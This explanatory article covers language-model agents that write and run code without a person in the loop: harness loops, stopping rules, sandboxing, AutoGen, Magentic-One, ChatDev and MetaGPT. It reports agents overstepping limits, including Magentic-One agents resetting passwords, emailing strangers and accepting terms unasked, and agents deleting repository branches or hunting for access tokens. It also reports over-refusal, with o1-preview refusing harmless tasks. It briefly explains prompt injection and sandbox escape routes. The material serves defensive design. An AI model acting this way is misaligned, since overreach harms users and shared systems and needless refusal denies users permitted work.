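# Headless code generation and execution: language-model agents that write and run code without a human in the loop

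## What a headless generate-and-run loop is

In headless code generation and execution, a language model writes code, an ordinary program runs it, and the output goes back to the model, which writes more code in response. No person approves steps or answers questions during this loop. Developers use such systems to repair failing tests, check changes inside build scripts and run scheduled jobs. The subject involves both software engineering and computer security, because these systems have to produce working programs and do so by running code that nobody has read.

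A language model by itself produces only text. It becomes an *agent* when it acts in repeated steps, calling tools and reading what they return. A *tool call* is structured text in which the model names an action and its details, such as a shell command. The *harness*, the ordinary program around the model, carries out these calls because the model cannot. It also builds the model's prompts and determines when to stop. In *Code as Agent Harness*, Fu, Wei and colleagues (2026) also count sandboxes, memory and permission boundaries as parts of the harness. They argue that autonomy depends on the reliability of this layer as well as on the model's reasoning.

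The *executor* is the part of the harness that runs the model's code. It returns *execution feedback*: printed output, error messages, test results and the exit code. The exit code is a number that a program returns when it ends, by convention zero for success.

*Headless* means that the system runs without an interactive user. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, uses the word for running its coding agent, Claude Code, from scripts with no interactive interface. The term refers only to the absence of a user, so a headless agent can work under stricter rules than an agent with a person at the keyboard.

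### The loop, step by step

The basic design fits in a few lines of pseudocode:

```
history = [instructions, list of tools, task]

repeat:
    reply = model(history)
    add reply to history

    if reply contains no tool call:
        stop("model finished")

    for each call in reply:
        if permission_rules_allow(call):
            result = executor(call, timeout)
        else:
            result = "denied"
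        add result to history        # execution feedback

    if tests_pass():
        stop("tests pass")           # optional
    if steps, time or spending has reached its limit:
        stop("limit reached")
```

The harness assembles a prompt and sends it to the model. If the reply contains a tool call, the harness checks it against the *permission rules*, which someone sets before the run to allow or forbid classes of actions. If the call is allowed, the executor runs it. The harness then adds the result or the refusal to the history, which it sends to the model on the next pass. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes the same cycle in Codex CLI, OpenAI's coding agent for a developer's own machine.

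Suppose a function, `parse_price`, converts text to a number using Python's `float`. A developer adds a test that checks that the text `1,200` becomes 1200. On the first pass, the model makes a tool call to run the tests, and the executor returns an error because Python could not convert the string to a number. On the second pass, the model submits a patch that deletes commas before the conversion, then makes another call to run the tests. The new test passes, but an older test that gives the function the integer 5 now fails, because integers have no `replace` method. On the third pass, the model changes the patch so that the function converts its input to text before deleting the commas, and all the tests pass. A harness that checks the tests itself stops here. Without that check, the loop runs once more and stops when the model replies with a short message and no tool call.

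The first patch was reasonable, and a reader could easily have approved it. Running it exposed the fault, and the error message narrowed down the repair, which is why execution belongs inside the loop.

The history grows with every pass, and Codex sends all of it to the model each time. The total text sent over a conversation therefore grows roughly with the square of the conversation's length. Bolin explains that reusing the computation for the unchanged beginning keeps the work of running the model closer to linear. When the history approaches the context window, the most text a model can take in at once, the harness replaces older messages with a summary. Anthropic warns in its documentation that specific instructions from early in a session may be lost in the summary, and recommends putting lasting rules in a file that the harness inserts into every request.

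### When the loop stops

The loop usually stops when the model replies without a tool call, but such a reply is weak evidence that the work is done. As Bolin points out, the final message may be a question for the user. In a headless run, that question ends the loop and nobody answers it.

Passing tests are stronger evidence, but only about what the tests cover. In Germany, `1,50` means one and a half, but the repaired `parse_price` turns it into 150, and no test in the example catches this.

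Limits on steps, time and money also end a run, whether or not it has succeeded. Anthropic gives the example of an agent that repairs three failing tests in four turns: it runs the tests, reads the files, edits the files and reruns the tests, and reports. A cap of two turns would have ended that run before the edit. Without a cap, a request such as "improve this codebase" can run for a very long time. An example in *Budget*, part of Docker's documentation for its agent software, caps a run at 50 cents, 100,000 tokens (the fragments of text that models process) and ten minutes. All three settings are optional, and a run without them has no limit.

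Spending can exceed even a money limit, because Claude Code can count the cost of a response only after the response arrives. The overrun can be as much as the price of that response, plus whatever any subagents (agents that the main agent started for parts of the task) spend before they stop.

A harness also has to distinguish failures the model can repair from events that should end the run. *Notes on mini-swe-agent* (Gulati, 2025) describes how one very small agent does this. When a reply is badly formatted or a command takes too long, the agent adds an error message to the conversation and continues the loop. A completed submission or an exhausted limit ends the run with a status. A headless harness needs these rules in advance because no developer is there to sort out an ambiguous failure, as one could in an interactive session.

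### From scoring programs to acting through them

Researchers were running model-written code before the loop existed. In *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021) introduced Codex, an OpenAI model for writing Python whose name the company later reused for its agents. They wrote 164 programming problems by hand, with an average of 7.7 tests each, and ran the model's programs against the tests. Until then, researchers had mostly scored generated code by how closely its text matched a reference solution, which is a poor measure because two programs can look alike and behave differently.

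Their measure, pass@k, is the chance that at least one of *k* attempts passes every test. To estimate it they drew *n* = 200 programs for each problem, counted the number *c* that passed, and averaged this quantity over the problems:

pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

Here C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose *b* items from *a*, so the fraction is the chance that a random set of *k* programs contains no correct one. If 20 of the 200 programs pass, pass@1 is 10% and pass@10 is about 66%. The largest Codex model solved 28.8% of the problems with one attempt and 70.2% with a hundred.

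Those hundred attempts were sampled independently. The researchers received the test results as a score and never passed them back to the model, so it could not use the first program's failure to improve the second. Chen and colleagues described the method as approximating how programmers try things and fix bugs.

By 2024 researchers had built agents that could use tools and debug the code they wrote. *From LLMs to LLM-based Agents for Software Engineering* (Jin, Huang and colleagues, 2024) reviewed 139 papers and distinguished these agents from models that suggest code. The purpose of the code also changed that year. The 2021 programs were *products*, meaning programs that someone intends to keep. Code can also be the *action*, a script that carries out a plan and is no longer needed once it has run.

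In *Executable Code Actions Elicit Better LLM Agents*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2024) tested whether code is a good format for agents' actions. Agents had usually requested tools one at a time, in plain text or in JSON, a format for structured data. The researchers let 17 models write Python instead, so that a single action could loop over many inputs or pass one tool's output to another. On 82 tasks, with at most ten turns each, code gave 12 of the models their best or joint-best success rate. The strongest model, a version of GPT-4, solved 74.4% of the tasks with code, 53.7% with text and 52.4% with JSON, and needed about two fewer turns with code. The team had designed these tasks to require several tools in combination, which is where loops and variables help most. On single tool calls, the advantage was small for many models. All of these models are now obsolete, so the percentages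 are mainly of historical interest.

Agents still use the technique, though the earlier figures are dated. In Anthropic's *Code execution with MCP*, from November 2025, an agent that needs a few rows of a 10,000-row spreadsheet writes a script to filter it, so the model reads five rows instead of all of them. (MCP, the Model Context Protocol, is a standard for connecting models to outside tools.) In a test described in Red Hat's *Code execution with MCP* (2026), with 38 tools on four servers, the technique cut token overhead by 53% on identical tasks. Harnesses have also become simpler. According to mini-swe-agent's page on PyPI, the public index of Python packages, much of the special tooling its developers built for agents in 2024 became unnecessary as models improved. Their newer agent has one tool, the command shell.

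A coding agent produces both kinds of code in one run. In the earlier example, the change to `parse_price` is a product, and the command that runs the tests is an action. A reviewer can check a product later, before anyone relies on it, but an action must be checked before it runs because it takes effect immediately. The distinction is less clear when an agent saves a throwaway script and reuses it, which Fu and colleagues include among the ways agents keep state.

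### The jobs of the absent person

In an interactive session, a person approves actions, supplies missing facts, notices when the work has drifted and accepts the result. The designer of a headless loop has to find another way to do each of these jobs or go without it.

Approval is the most visible of these. An interactive harness shows an *approval prompt*, a request that a person allow one action before it happens. This check is less careful than it sounds, since Claude Code's users accept 93% of the prompts, according to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*. A headless harness can use permission rules instead, or an automatic classifier, which is the standard choice on several Anthropic plans, according to the company's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*. The harness also needs a default for requests that remain undecided. When no program is there to answer for the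 user, headless Claude Code denies any request that would have produced a prompt. Interactive Claude Code also asks whether the user trusts a folder, but the headless version does not. Unless the developer chooses a stripped-down mode, it runs commands that the project's settings file attaches to the session, even in a folder nobody has trusted.

Missing facts are harder to handle. A developer could have mentioned in five seconds that the shop also sells in Germany, but nobody can do that in a headless run. Anthropic provides a setting for unattended runs that removes the agent's tools for asking a person questions. The facts have to be in the task description or somewhere the agent can look them up. Otherwise the model guesses or the run fails.

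Drift is a slow departure from the task in which no single step looks wrong. Catching it is probably the human job with the weakest automated substitute. An agent might fix a test, tidy the function, then reorganise the module around it, and a check on individual actions may pass every step. Summarising the history makes drift worse if the summary omits the sentence that limited the task. Capping the number of steps limits the damage. A second agent can also compare the work with the original request, and some frameworks assign agents the roles of reviewer and tester, but that agent is a model too and can miss the same problems as the first.

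The agent often submits a patch for a person to accept or reject later, such as the next morning. If no one reviews it, the tests and the exit code are used to decide whether to accept the work. A script that checks only the exit code can miss problems. For example, if the configuration of an external tool server is invalid, Claude Code skips that server, finishes the run and can still return a successful exit code. The script has to check a separate field to find out that the agent worked without the tool.

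### Where the code runs

When no one reads a command before it runs, much of the protection has to come from the environment it runs in. A *sandbox* is an environment that limits which files, network addresses and system functions running code can reach. Designers can also restrict the programming language so that code cannot express certain operations, but sandboxing is more common.

The lightest form is a restricted process. The code runs as an ordinary program on the host, the underlying machine, and the operating system blocks some of its requests, such as writing outside one folder. The process shares the host's kernel, the core of the operating system that controls files, memory and devices, and usually the host's installed software and user account as well. A *container* is an isolated set of processes with its own view of files and network. It still shares the host's kernel, so a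 kernel flaw can let code escape. A careless setting that exposes a host folder can also let code out. A virtual machine runs its own kernel on simulated hardware. It shares only the physical machine and the hypervisor, the software that simulates the hardware. This gives code fewer ways to escape, but a virtual machine uses more memory and usually starts more slowly.

Chen and colleagues faced this choice in 2021, when their programs only answered test questions. They wanted to stop the programs from changing the host, persisting on it, or sending data away. They judged ordinary containers too weak, because containers can share host resources, and used gVisor, which emulates those resources, adding a boundary between container and host. To keep data from leaving over the network, they used firewall rules that blocked all inbound and outbound connections except those needed to control the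 experiment.

Isolating the file system does little to limit an agent that holds a password to something outside it. If a virtual machine contains a credential for the company's database and can reach the database, a script inside can delete the data without escaping the machine. In Anthropic's log of internal incidents, agents deleted remote branches of a code repository, uploaded an engineer's access token to a computing cluster and tried to change a production database. The damage or exposure in these cases was in shared systems outside the agent's working folder. A read-only credential, or one that expires when the task ends, would limit such an agent more than a better container would.

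A sandbox may not cover every tool an agent uses. The one in Codex CLI applies to the shell tool that Codex provides, but Bolin notes that tools from outside servers must enforce their own limits. People can also misconfigure a sandbox, so *SandboxEval* (2025) offers a way to evaluate whether an environment is suitable for untrusted model-written code. Even a well-configured sandbox doesn't keep bugs out of the finished code, so the German price bug still leaves the virtual machine as part of the patch.

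### Injection, mistakes and overreach

*Prompt injection* is text that makes an agent follow an outsider's instructions when the agent reads it in a web page, a comment in a source file, the output of a command or other material. The loop is vulnerable because the harness adds tool results to the same history as the user's request, and the model has to work out from context which instructions to follow. Labels on the messages help, but they don't guarantee that the model will ignore commands inside a document.

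Agents also do harm without an attacker. Anthropic separates honest mistakes from what it calls overeager behaviour. In a mistake, the agent has the facts wrong. One agent, asked to "cancel my job", searched a computing cluster, picked the job with the most similar name and tried to delete it, though it could have been someone else's. In overeager behaviour, the agent pursues the user's goal by means the user never authorised. For example, another agent met a login error and began searching configuration files for other access tokens. Anthropic lists a fourth cause, a misaligned model pursuing its own goal, but wrote in March 2026 that it was not seeing this in practice. These categories don't cover a user who openly asks for something harmful, since the agent is then doing what its user told it to.

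The distinction affects which safeguard to use. Clearer names and better information reduce mistakes, and an explicit statement of scope helps against overreach. Neither does much against an injected instruction, which calls for limits on what the agent reads and what it can access afterwards. Blocking the harmful action works in every case, if something recognises the action as harmful. When Claude Code's auto mode blocks an action, it tells the model, so that the model can try another approach. After three refusals in a row or twenty in total, it asks a person to step in, or ends the process if the run is headless.

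### A small risk, many times over

A long run can contain hundreds or thousands of commands, so even a small chance of harm per command can add up. Suppose each command has a 0.1% chance of doing harm, independently of the others. The chance that 1,000 commands in a row are all harmless is 0.999^1000, or about 37%, which leaves a 63% chance of at least one harm. A safeguard that cuts the rate per command tenfold, to 0.01%, lowers the chance for the run to about 9.5%.

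The 0.1% is only an illustration, and the risk can vary between commands, since deleting a folder is more dangerous than listing one. This variation has little effect on the overall risk. If 50 of the 1,000 commands carry a 2% risk each and the rest carry none, the average is unchanged and the overall risk is still about 64%.

The 63% figure depends heavily on the assumption that commands fail independently. But the same model writes every command from the same history, so an early error can spoil every later command. If one run in a thousand goes wrong at every command and the rest are clean, the chance of harm is 0.1% for each command and also for the whole run. If every run instead contains exactly one harmful command, the chance for the run is 100%. Only data on how failures cluster could show where a real system falls between these extremes. Prompt injection fits the independence assumption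 worst, because an attacker's text may be in a file that every run reads.

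## AutoGen: one agent writes the code and another runs it

AutoGen is an open-source *multi-agent framework*, software that splits a task among several agents and passes messages between them. Wu, Bansal and colleagues (2023), from Microsoft Research and three universities, introduced it in the paper *AutoGen*. In its simplest arrangement, the generate-and-run loop is a chat in which one agent writes code, a second runs it, and the output becomes the next message.

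The *assistant agent* uses a language model to write the code, and the *user proxy* runs it. The user proxy is named for the person who would otherwise paste the code into a terminal, and by default it has no language model. AutoGen calls anything that sends and receives messages an "agent", so the user proxy counts as one, although it is essentially a code executor with a chat interface.

The user proxy checks each incoming message for code blocks. According to AutoGen's tutorial, the standard executor writes each block to a file, runs the file in a new process, and sends back the exit code and whatever the program printed. Variables are lost between blocks because each block has its own process, but saved files remain. Developers who need to keep a large dataset in memory can use a notebook-style executor instead. Both agents reply automatically to each message, so the conversation needs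 no separate program to direct it and continues until a stopping condition ends it.

Much of the control comes from the assistant's standing instructions, which are written in plain English. They tell the model to write complete programs, because the "user" cannot edit them, and to make the programs print their results. If a run fails, the model should fix the error and send the whole program again. When everything is done, it should end with the word TERMINATE.

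The instruction to print matters because the model can't see an answer that its code doesn't print. Wu and colleagues gave AutoGPT, an earlier agent, two hard maths problems three times each, and it failed all six times because its code ran without printing anything. On a full test set of 5,000 maths problems, AutoGen's two agents, using GPT-4, solved 69.48%, while GPT-4 alone solved 55.18%.

### The person as a setting

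In AutoGen, removing the person takes one line of configuration, the fourth in this example:

```python
assistant = AssistantAgent("assistant", llm_config=model_settings)
user_proxy = UserProxyAgent(
    "user_proxy",
    human_input_mode="NEVER",
    max_consecutive_auto_reply=10,
    code_execution_config={"work_dir": "coding", "use_docker": True},
)
user_proxy.initiate_chat(assistant, message="Plot this year's sales.")
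```

The input mode has three possible values, and it also changes the effect of the next line, the limit on automatic replies:

| Mode | When AutoGen asks a person | What the reply limit does |
|---|---|---|
| ALWAYS | Before every reply | Nothing |
| TERMINATE | When a stopping condition is met | Prompts the person, whose answer restarts the count |
| NEVER | Never | Ends the conversation |

A user proxy starts in ALWAYS mode by default. At each prompt, the person can type feedback, end the conversation or skip. Skipping triggers the automatic reply, which runs any code in the message, so skipping has the same effect as approving the code. Headless Claude Code does the opposite by default and denies any action that nobody has made a decision about.

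TERMINATE is a weaker check because the code has already run by the time AutoGen prompts for human input. The person can then only judge the result and send the agents back to work.

In the NEVER mode, the run ends when a message passes the stopping test or the agent reaches its reply limit. The stopping test is often a text match. In AutoGen's tutorial on human input, two agents play a guessing game that ends when a message contains "53", so the guess "Is it more than 53?" would also end it. In a coding conversation the word is usually TERMINATE, and the run stops when the model outputs it, whether or not the task is finished.

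Many developers have trouble with the rules for ending a task. Wang, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *An Empirical Study of Agent Developer Practices in AI Agent Frameworks*, analysed 8,710 developer discussions and identified ten widely used frameworks, including AutoGen. These rules accounted for 25.6% of the problems found in the study.

Wu and colleagues recommend starting in ALWAYS mode even when the goal is an autonomous system. The developer can then watch for odd cases, improve the instructions, and switch to NEVER after some small-scale success. The advice is sensible, but a few supervised successes are good evidence only for tasks similar to the ones the developer watched.

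### One task, message by message

In AutoGen's tutorial on code execution, two agents work out the 14th Fibonacci number. The tutorial used ALWAYS mode, but the person skipped every prompt, so messages passed between the agents as they would have in NEVER mode.

In the first message, the executing agent sent the writer only the task. The writer, which used GPT-4, replied with a Python function, a line to print the result, and a remark that the sequence usually starts with 0 and 1. The executing agent extracted the code, ran it, and returned an exit code of 0 and the output 233 in the third message. In the fourth, the writer reported the answer as 233, listed the sequence, and ended with TERMINATE.

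A headless version needs a stopping test that finds this word at the end of a longer message. If the test accepts only the word by itself, the two agents continue until they reach the reply limit.

The answer 233 is correct if the sequence starts with 0 and 1, but many people start it with 1 and 1, which makes the 14th number 377. Both versions of the code run without error, so running them could not show which start was intended, though the person who set the task could have said.

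In the tutorial's next task, the pair had to plot the gains in Tesla's and Meta's share prices since the start of the year. The writer sent two blocks, a command to install three packages and a script to download the prices and draw the chart. Both ran, the exit code was 0, and the writer asked the user to check the image. But the chart was wrong, because the script added up the daily percentage changes instead of compounding them. If a share falls 10% and then rises 10%, it is down 1%, but this script would plot a gain of zero. In a headless run nobody would look at the image, and a loop that relied only on the exit code would accept the chart.

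### From the host to a container

Those two blocks ran directly on the developer's computer. The agents had a temporary working folder, but the install command looked for packages in the Python installation in the developer's home folder. They were all there already, so the command changed nothing. Still, the working folder only determines where AutoGen saves its files and doesn't confine the code.

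Before version 0.2.8, AutoGen had code execution switched on by default and ran the code on the host, where AutoGen itself was running, unless the user chose otherwise. From that version on, it runs code in a Docker container by default, unless AutoGen is already inside a container. The developers explained in Microsoft's *Code execution in docker* (23 January 2024) that new users in particular could easily overlook the risk of running code on the host.

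If Docker is not running, AutoGen stops with an error instead of running the code on the host, so a user can't lose the protection without noticing. The developers knew that this would break some existing programs, and users can still choose to run code on the host. One setting does this for a single agent, and an environment variable does it for all of them.

The container does not isolate the code completely. AutoGen connects the working folder to it, so the code can still alter or delete anything the user puts there. A task like the share-price chart also needs internet access, which the code can use to send data out. Microsoft's *Command Line Code Executors*, part of AutoGen's later documentation, describes a single container that runs all the commands. Later blocks of code can therefore use software that earlier blocks installed, but any damage from earlier blocks also remains.

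### A separate agent to check the code

A container limits what code can reach, but it does not check the code itself. Wu and colleagues tested such a check in OptiGuide, a system that answers questions about supply-chain plans. A manager might ask what would happen if the company stopped shipping coffee from one supplier to one roastery.

Three agents handle the question. The Commander is the *orchestrator*, the agent that hands work to the others and collects their results. It passes the question to the Writer, which writes code that adds the new restriction to the company's mathematical model. The Commander then sends the code to the Safeguard, which only checks for dangers such as malicious code or information leaks. If the Safeguard clears the code, the Commander runs it and asks the Writer to explain the result. If the Safeguard objects, or the code fails, the Commander returns the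 problem to the Writer for another attempt. This repeats until the user has an answer or time runs out.

To test the Safeguard, the researchers prepared 100 coding tasks, half safe and half unsafe. They compared the separate agents with a single agent that both wrote the code and checked it. Both designs included a check, so the experiment measures the value of separating the two jobs. Separating them raised the F1 score for spotting unsafe code by 8% with GPT-4 and by 35% with the weaker GPT-3.5-turbo.

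The F1 score combines *precision*, the share of flagged programs that really are unsafe, with *recall*, the share of unsafe programs that the checker flags:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

The F1 score gives false alarms and misses equal weight, which doesn't suit an agent that runs code. A false alarm only leads to another round of writing, but a miss lets harmful code run. Suppose one checker catches 45 of 50 unsafe programs and wrongly flags five safe ones, while another catches 41 and flags no safe ones. Both have an F1 score of about 0.90, but the first lets five unsafe programs run and the second lets nine.

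Retries add to this problem because each time the Writer revises a rejected program, it can see the Safeguard's objection, and the Safeguard has another chance to miss something. The experiment measured how well the system spotted unsafe code, but a developer would also want to know how often unsafe code eventually got past the Safeguard.

The gain was much larger for the weaker model. Perhaps weaker models have more trouble following two sets of instructions at once. If so, separating them would matter less as models improve, but two models are too few to establish this.

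Automation saved time in a test where an experienced programmer tried ten supply-chain questions with OptiGuide and with ChatGPT's own code tool. The programmer got eight right with each, but the average time was about a minute and a half with OptiGuide and 4 minutes 35 seconds with ChatGPT. ChatGPT's tool could not run the optimisation software that the task required, so the programmer had to copy the code out and run it by hand.

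### What Magentic-One's agents did unasked

A year later, another Microsoft team used AutoGen to build Magentic-One (Fourney, Bansal and colleagues, 2024), a more ambitious system in which five agents work on general tasks: an Orchestrator, a web browser, a file reader, a Coder and a ComputerTerminal. As in AutoGen's original division, the Coder uses a model to write programs and the ComputerTerminal, which has no model, runs them.

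The Orchestrator keeps a written plan. Before each step, it answers five questions about the team's progress, including whether the task is complete and whether the agents are repeating the same steps. When the work has stalled too many times, it revises the plan and starts again. The best version of the system solved 38% of the test questions in GAIA, a benchmark for general assistants, while people score 92%.

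The agents also did things nobody had asked for. During development, a configuration error stopped them from logging in to a test website. They kept trying until the site suspended the account, then tried to reset its password. Agents working on an imitation of Reddit noticed that it was not the real site and tried to go to the real one. Agents also accepted cookie notices and terms of service without consulting anyone. In a few cases they tried to recruit people to help by posting on social media or emailing textbook authors. Once they drafted a freedom-of-information request to a government body.

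Most of this is overreach as described in the previous section, but the Reddit episode is closer to a misunderstanding. The task used the name Reddit for an imitation site, and the researchers dealt with the confusion by explaining in the instructions how the imitation differed from the real site.

The agents succeeded in accepting cookie notices and terms of service, but network restrictions kept them from reaching the real Reddit. Their attempts to recruit people failed because they lacked the necessary accounts or tools, or because a human observer stopped them. Network restrictions and missing accounts work just as well without supervision, but a headless run has no equivalent of the observer unless the designer builds one.

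Fourney and colleagues concluded that agents need as much oversight as possible and strict *least privilege*, meaning only the access their task requires. They also wanted agents to recognise actions that are hard to reverse, such as deleting files, sending emails and submitting forms. Before such an action, the system should pause and ask a person. A headless system can adopt least privilege unchanged, but it can pause only if it can save its work and wait, perhaps for hours, until someone answers.

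The team also saw the opposite failure, in which a model refuses harmless tasks. When OpenAI's o1-preview model filled some of the roles, it refused 26% of the tasks on one test site, a copy of the code-hosting service GitLab. One of these was a harmless request to create a group and add members. In a headless run, each such refusal is a failed job, which gives developers a reason to loosen the rules.

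The report is evidence that the unasked actions happened, but it gives no rates for them. Both the report and the Safeguard experiment used models from 2024 or earlier, ranging from GPT-3.5-turbo to o1-preview. Developers in 2026 use far more capable models, and they can't infer from these results how often a current model would miss unsafe code or overstep its task.

### AutoGen's successor

Microsoft (2025) introduced AutoGen's successor, Agent Framework, on 1 October 2025. It merges AutoGen with Semantic Kernel, the company's toolkit for adding language models to business software. AutoGen had offered experimental ways for agents to work together, and Semantic Kernel had the stability and monitoring that companies wanted. Wang, Xu and colleagues likewise found that AutoGen was among the best frameworks for quick prototypes but among the hardest to maintain. AutoGen had entered maintenance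 mode by October 2025, according to Cloud Summit's *Microsoft Agent Framework*. Microsoft (2026) released version 1.0 of Agent Framework on 3 April 2026 with a commitment to long-term support.

AG2, a separate project that grew out of AutoGen's code, keeps the older design. AG2's *human in the loop* includes the same three input modes, and AG2's *code execution* advises against running code on the host in production.

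Agent Framework moves much of the control out of the chat and into *workflows*, graphs that connect agents and ordinary functions and set out which step can follow which. The agents themselves call models and tools. The workflow features Microsoft lists include support for a human in the loop and *checkpointing*, which saves the state of a run so that it can resume later. A developer can make running code a separate step that needs a human decision first. With a checkpoint, the run should be able to wait for that decision without anyone at the terminal, as the pause in Fourney and colleagues' recommendations requires. The developer still has to include the approval step, and a workflow without one is as headless as AutoGen in its NEVER mode.

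## ChatDev and MetaGPT: software teams made of language models

AutoGen lets a developer choose the agents and decide what each one does. ChatDev and MetaGPT, two open-source frameworks that also appeared in 2023, come with predefined agents and roles, organised like a software company. The user types one line, such as "develop a Gomoku game" (a five-in-a-row board game). Agents with job titles then produce a plan, the code and the tests without further input from the user.

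One language model plays every role, and the roles differ mainly in the standing instructions the framework gives the model as programmer, reviewer or tester. They can also differ in the input they receive and the tools they have.

### ChatDev's chain of conversations

*ChatDev* (Qian, Liu and colleagues, 2023) divides software development into design, coding and testing. The agents agree on a design, write the code, and fill in any placeholders they left. They then review the code by reading it and test it by running it.

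Two agents handle each of these five subtasks through conversation. The *instructor* gives directions and the *assistant* replies with a solution. During review, for example, a reviewer might point out a possible endless loop, and the programmer sends back corrected code. The conversation ends when two successive modifications leave the code unchanged, or after ten rounds. The program may still be wrong at that point, since the code may have stopped changing only because the model failed to detect the remaining errors.

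Qian and colleagues list swapped roles, repeated instructions and fake replies among the problems that can arise when two copies of a model talk to each other. They try to prevent these with detailed instructions that specify each agent's subtask, role, tools and when to stop.

ChatDev also has the assistant ask the instructor for details before it answers, such as the exact name of a software library the program needs. This can bring out details that the model can supply but would otherwise have left out. It doesn't help with facts that only the user has, because the instructor runs on the same model as the assistant.

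ChatDev passes only the solution from each phase to the next, not the discussion. This keeps the prompts short, but any doubts the agents raised are lost unless they were included in the solution.

### MetaGPT's chain of documents

Hong, Zhuge and colleagues (2023), in *MetaGPT*, compared chat between agents to the game of telephone, in which a message becomes distorted as players whisper it down a line. Their agents exchange documents in fixed formats instead:

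| Agent | What it produces |
|---|---|
| Product Manager | A requirements document with goals, user stories, competing products and a list of features |
| Architect | A list of files, the data structures, the interfaces between parts and a diagram of how they call each other |
| Project Manager | A list of tasks, based on the code files |
| Engineer | The code |
| QA Engineer | Tests |

Each agent posts its documents to a shared pool and subscribes to the kinds it needs. For instance, the Architect subscribes mainly to the requirements document. An agent starts work once everything it depends on has arrived.

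In the first versions of MetaGPT, agents reviewed the code without running it and missed errors. Hong and colleagues therefore had the Engineer agent write its code, then write and run unit tests, which check small parts of a program separately. If a test fails, the Engineer compares the code with the requirements, the design and its record of earlier attempts, then corrects the code and tests it again, up to three times.

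With fixed formats, one badly formatted document can stop the whole team. *MASLab* (2025) examined an extreme case, the AgentVerse framework running on a small model. On a set of maths problems, 57% of its failures were format errors and the rest were wrong answers.

### One misunderstanding in every document

The model writes the requirements, the code, the tests and the verdict, so these can all agree and still be wrong. An example from Hong and colleagues shows how this could happen. The user asks for a Python program "such that you can draw an image with it", but the Product Manager's document describes a colour meter that displays the RGB values (the numbers that define a colour on a screen) as it moves. The Architect then designs a package called `color_meter` and, under the heading for anything unclear, writes that the requirement is clear.

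The paper doesn't explain the change. It also shows a finished "Drawing App", so the documents may come from two different runs. But suppose they all belong to one run.

The Engineer's published code defines a button for choosing a colour, which could be part of either program. The QA Engineer supplies two tests. One checks that the starting colour is black. The other sets a new colour and reads it back:

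```python
self.cp.color = new_color
self.assertEqual(self.cp.get_color(), new_color)
```

This test would pass even if the button did nothing, and neither test checks drawing. In the published test file, the line that imports the colour picker is only a comment, so running the file by itself would produce an error that an agent could repair in one step. Both tests should then pass, and the team would deliver a colour meter even though the user wanted a drawing program.

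Checking the code against the requirements wouldn't reveal the mistake, because the requirements contain it too. Even the section headed "Original Requirements" describes the colour meter. An agent would have to go back to the user's own sentence to notice the problem.

Adding more reviewers does little about this kind of error. Suppose that three reviewers each miss 20% of errors, independently of one another. All three would miss an error only 0.2³ = 0.8% of the time. Now suppose that one error in ten comes from a document that all the reviewers trust, and that none of them ever catches these. The share of errors that gets through is

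0.1 + 0.9 × 0.008 ≈ 10.7%

A fourth reviewer lowers it only to about 10.1%. These rates are invented, but they illustrate why having reviewers who can make different mistakes matters more than adding reviewers.

The problem also occurs outside programming. *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes a chain of forecasting agents that produced a confident probability even though the later agents didn't check whether the early evidence had any substance. Errors can also be deliberate, and researchers have attacked these frameworks by compromising one of the agents.

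The easiest remedy is probably for a person to read the requirements document before the team writes any code. A fully headless system could instead run tests that the user wrote in advance. It could also have a different model compare the finished program with the original request, without showing it the team's documents, though that model might still miss some of the same mistakes as the team's model.

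### The evaluations from 2023

Both groups of researchers tested their frameworks on models that are now obsolete, so the scores are history. Hong and colleagues used HumanEval, the 164 problems that Chen and colleagues wrote in 2021, and MBPP, a set of 427 short Python tasks. For larger programs they wrote 70 requests, including small games and data tools, and used seven of them to compare frameworks. They ran MetaGPT with and without the step in which the Engineer runs the code:

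| | Without running the code | With running the code |
|---|---|---|
| HumanEval, one attempt | 81.7% | 85.9% |
| MBPP, one attempt | 82.3% | 87.7% |
| How well larger programs run (1 to 4) | 3.67 | 3.75 |
| Corrections by a person, per program | 2.25 | 0.83 |
| Tokens per program | 24,613 | 31,255 |

(The first two figures for the setup that didn't run the code come from subtracting the reported gains.) Running the code reduced the corrections by almost two-thirds but used 27% more tokens.

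The value of the team itself is less clear. The researchers compared MetaGPT's HumanEval score of 85.9% with the 67% that OpenAI had published for GPT-4. But when they ran GPT-4 themselves, it averaged 72.4% with a plain prompt and 81.2% when they used a text-matching rule to extract the code from its replies. If the versions of GPT-4 were comparable, MetaGPT without the running step had almost no advantage over a single call to the model. HumanEval is a poor test of a team, though, because each problem requires only one function and leaves little for a product manager to do.

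Hong and colleagues also tested the roles on two software tasks. An Engineer alone scored 1.0 out of 4, meaning its programs didn't work, and needed ten corrections. Adding the three planning roles raised the score to 4.0 and reduced the corrections to 2.5, but cost 51% more. The difference is large, but two tasks are too few for a reliable estimate, and the lone Engineer also had less computation.

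Qian and colleagues tested ChatDev on GPT-3.5, with a collection of 1,200 requests for software. Their single-agent baseline was GPT-Engineer, which works out the whole program in one step. They measured *completeness*, the share of programs without placeholders, and *executability*, the share that ran. *Consistency* was a similarity score between the request and the code. Multiplying the three gave an overall quality score:

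| | Completeness | Executability | Consistency | Quality | Tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-Engineer | 0.50 | 0.36 | 0.79 | 0.14 | 7,183 |
| MetaGPT | 0.48 | 0.41 | 0.76 | 0.15 | 29,279 |
| ChatDev | 0.56 | 0.88 | 0.80 | 0.40 | 22,949 |

Most of ChatDev's lead comes from executability. A program could be complete and executable without being what the user requested, such as a colour meter instead of a drawing program, and the three systems' consistency scores barely differ. Human judges preferred ChatDev's programs to GPT-Engineer's in 90% of comparisons, but ChatDev used about three times as many tokens and took more than nine times as long.

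Running the code explains only part of the lead, since ChatDev's executability was already 0.81 before the testing phase. Removing the role descriptions had a larger effect, lowering executability from 0.88 to 0.58. The agents still worked in pairs in this experiment, so it shows that the wording of the instructions matters but provides little evidence about the number of agents. For example, a programmer told to prefer graphical interfaces built them, but without that instruction it wrote command-line programs. A developer could give a single agent the same instruction.

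Each framework outperformed the other in its own paper. In the MetaGPT experiments, MetaGPT's programs scored 3.75 out of 4 for how well they ran, compared with 2.25 for ChatDev's. In the ChatDev experiments, 88% of ChatDev's programs ran, compared with 41% of MetaGPT's. The two papers used different tasks, scoring rules and models. MetaGPT depended heavily on a strong model, and in a separate test on five tasks its score fell from 3.8 with GPT-4 to 2.8 with GPT-3.5.

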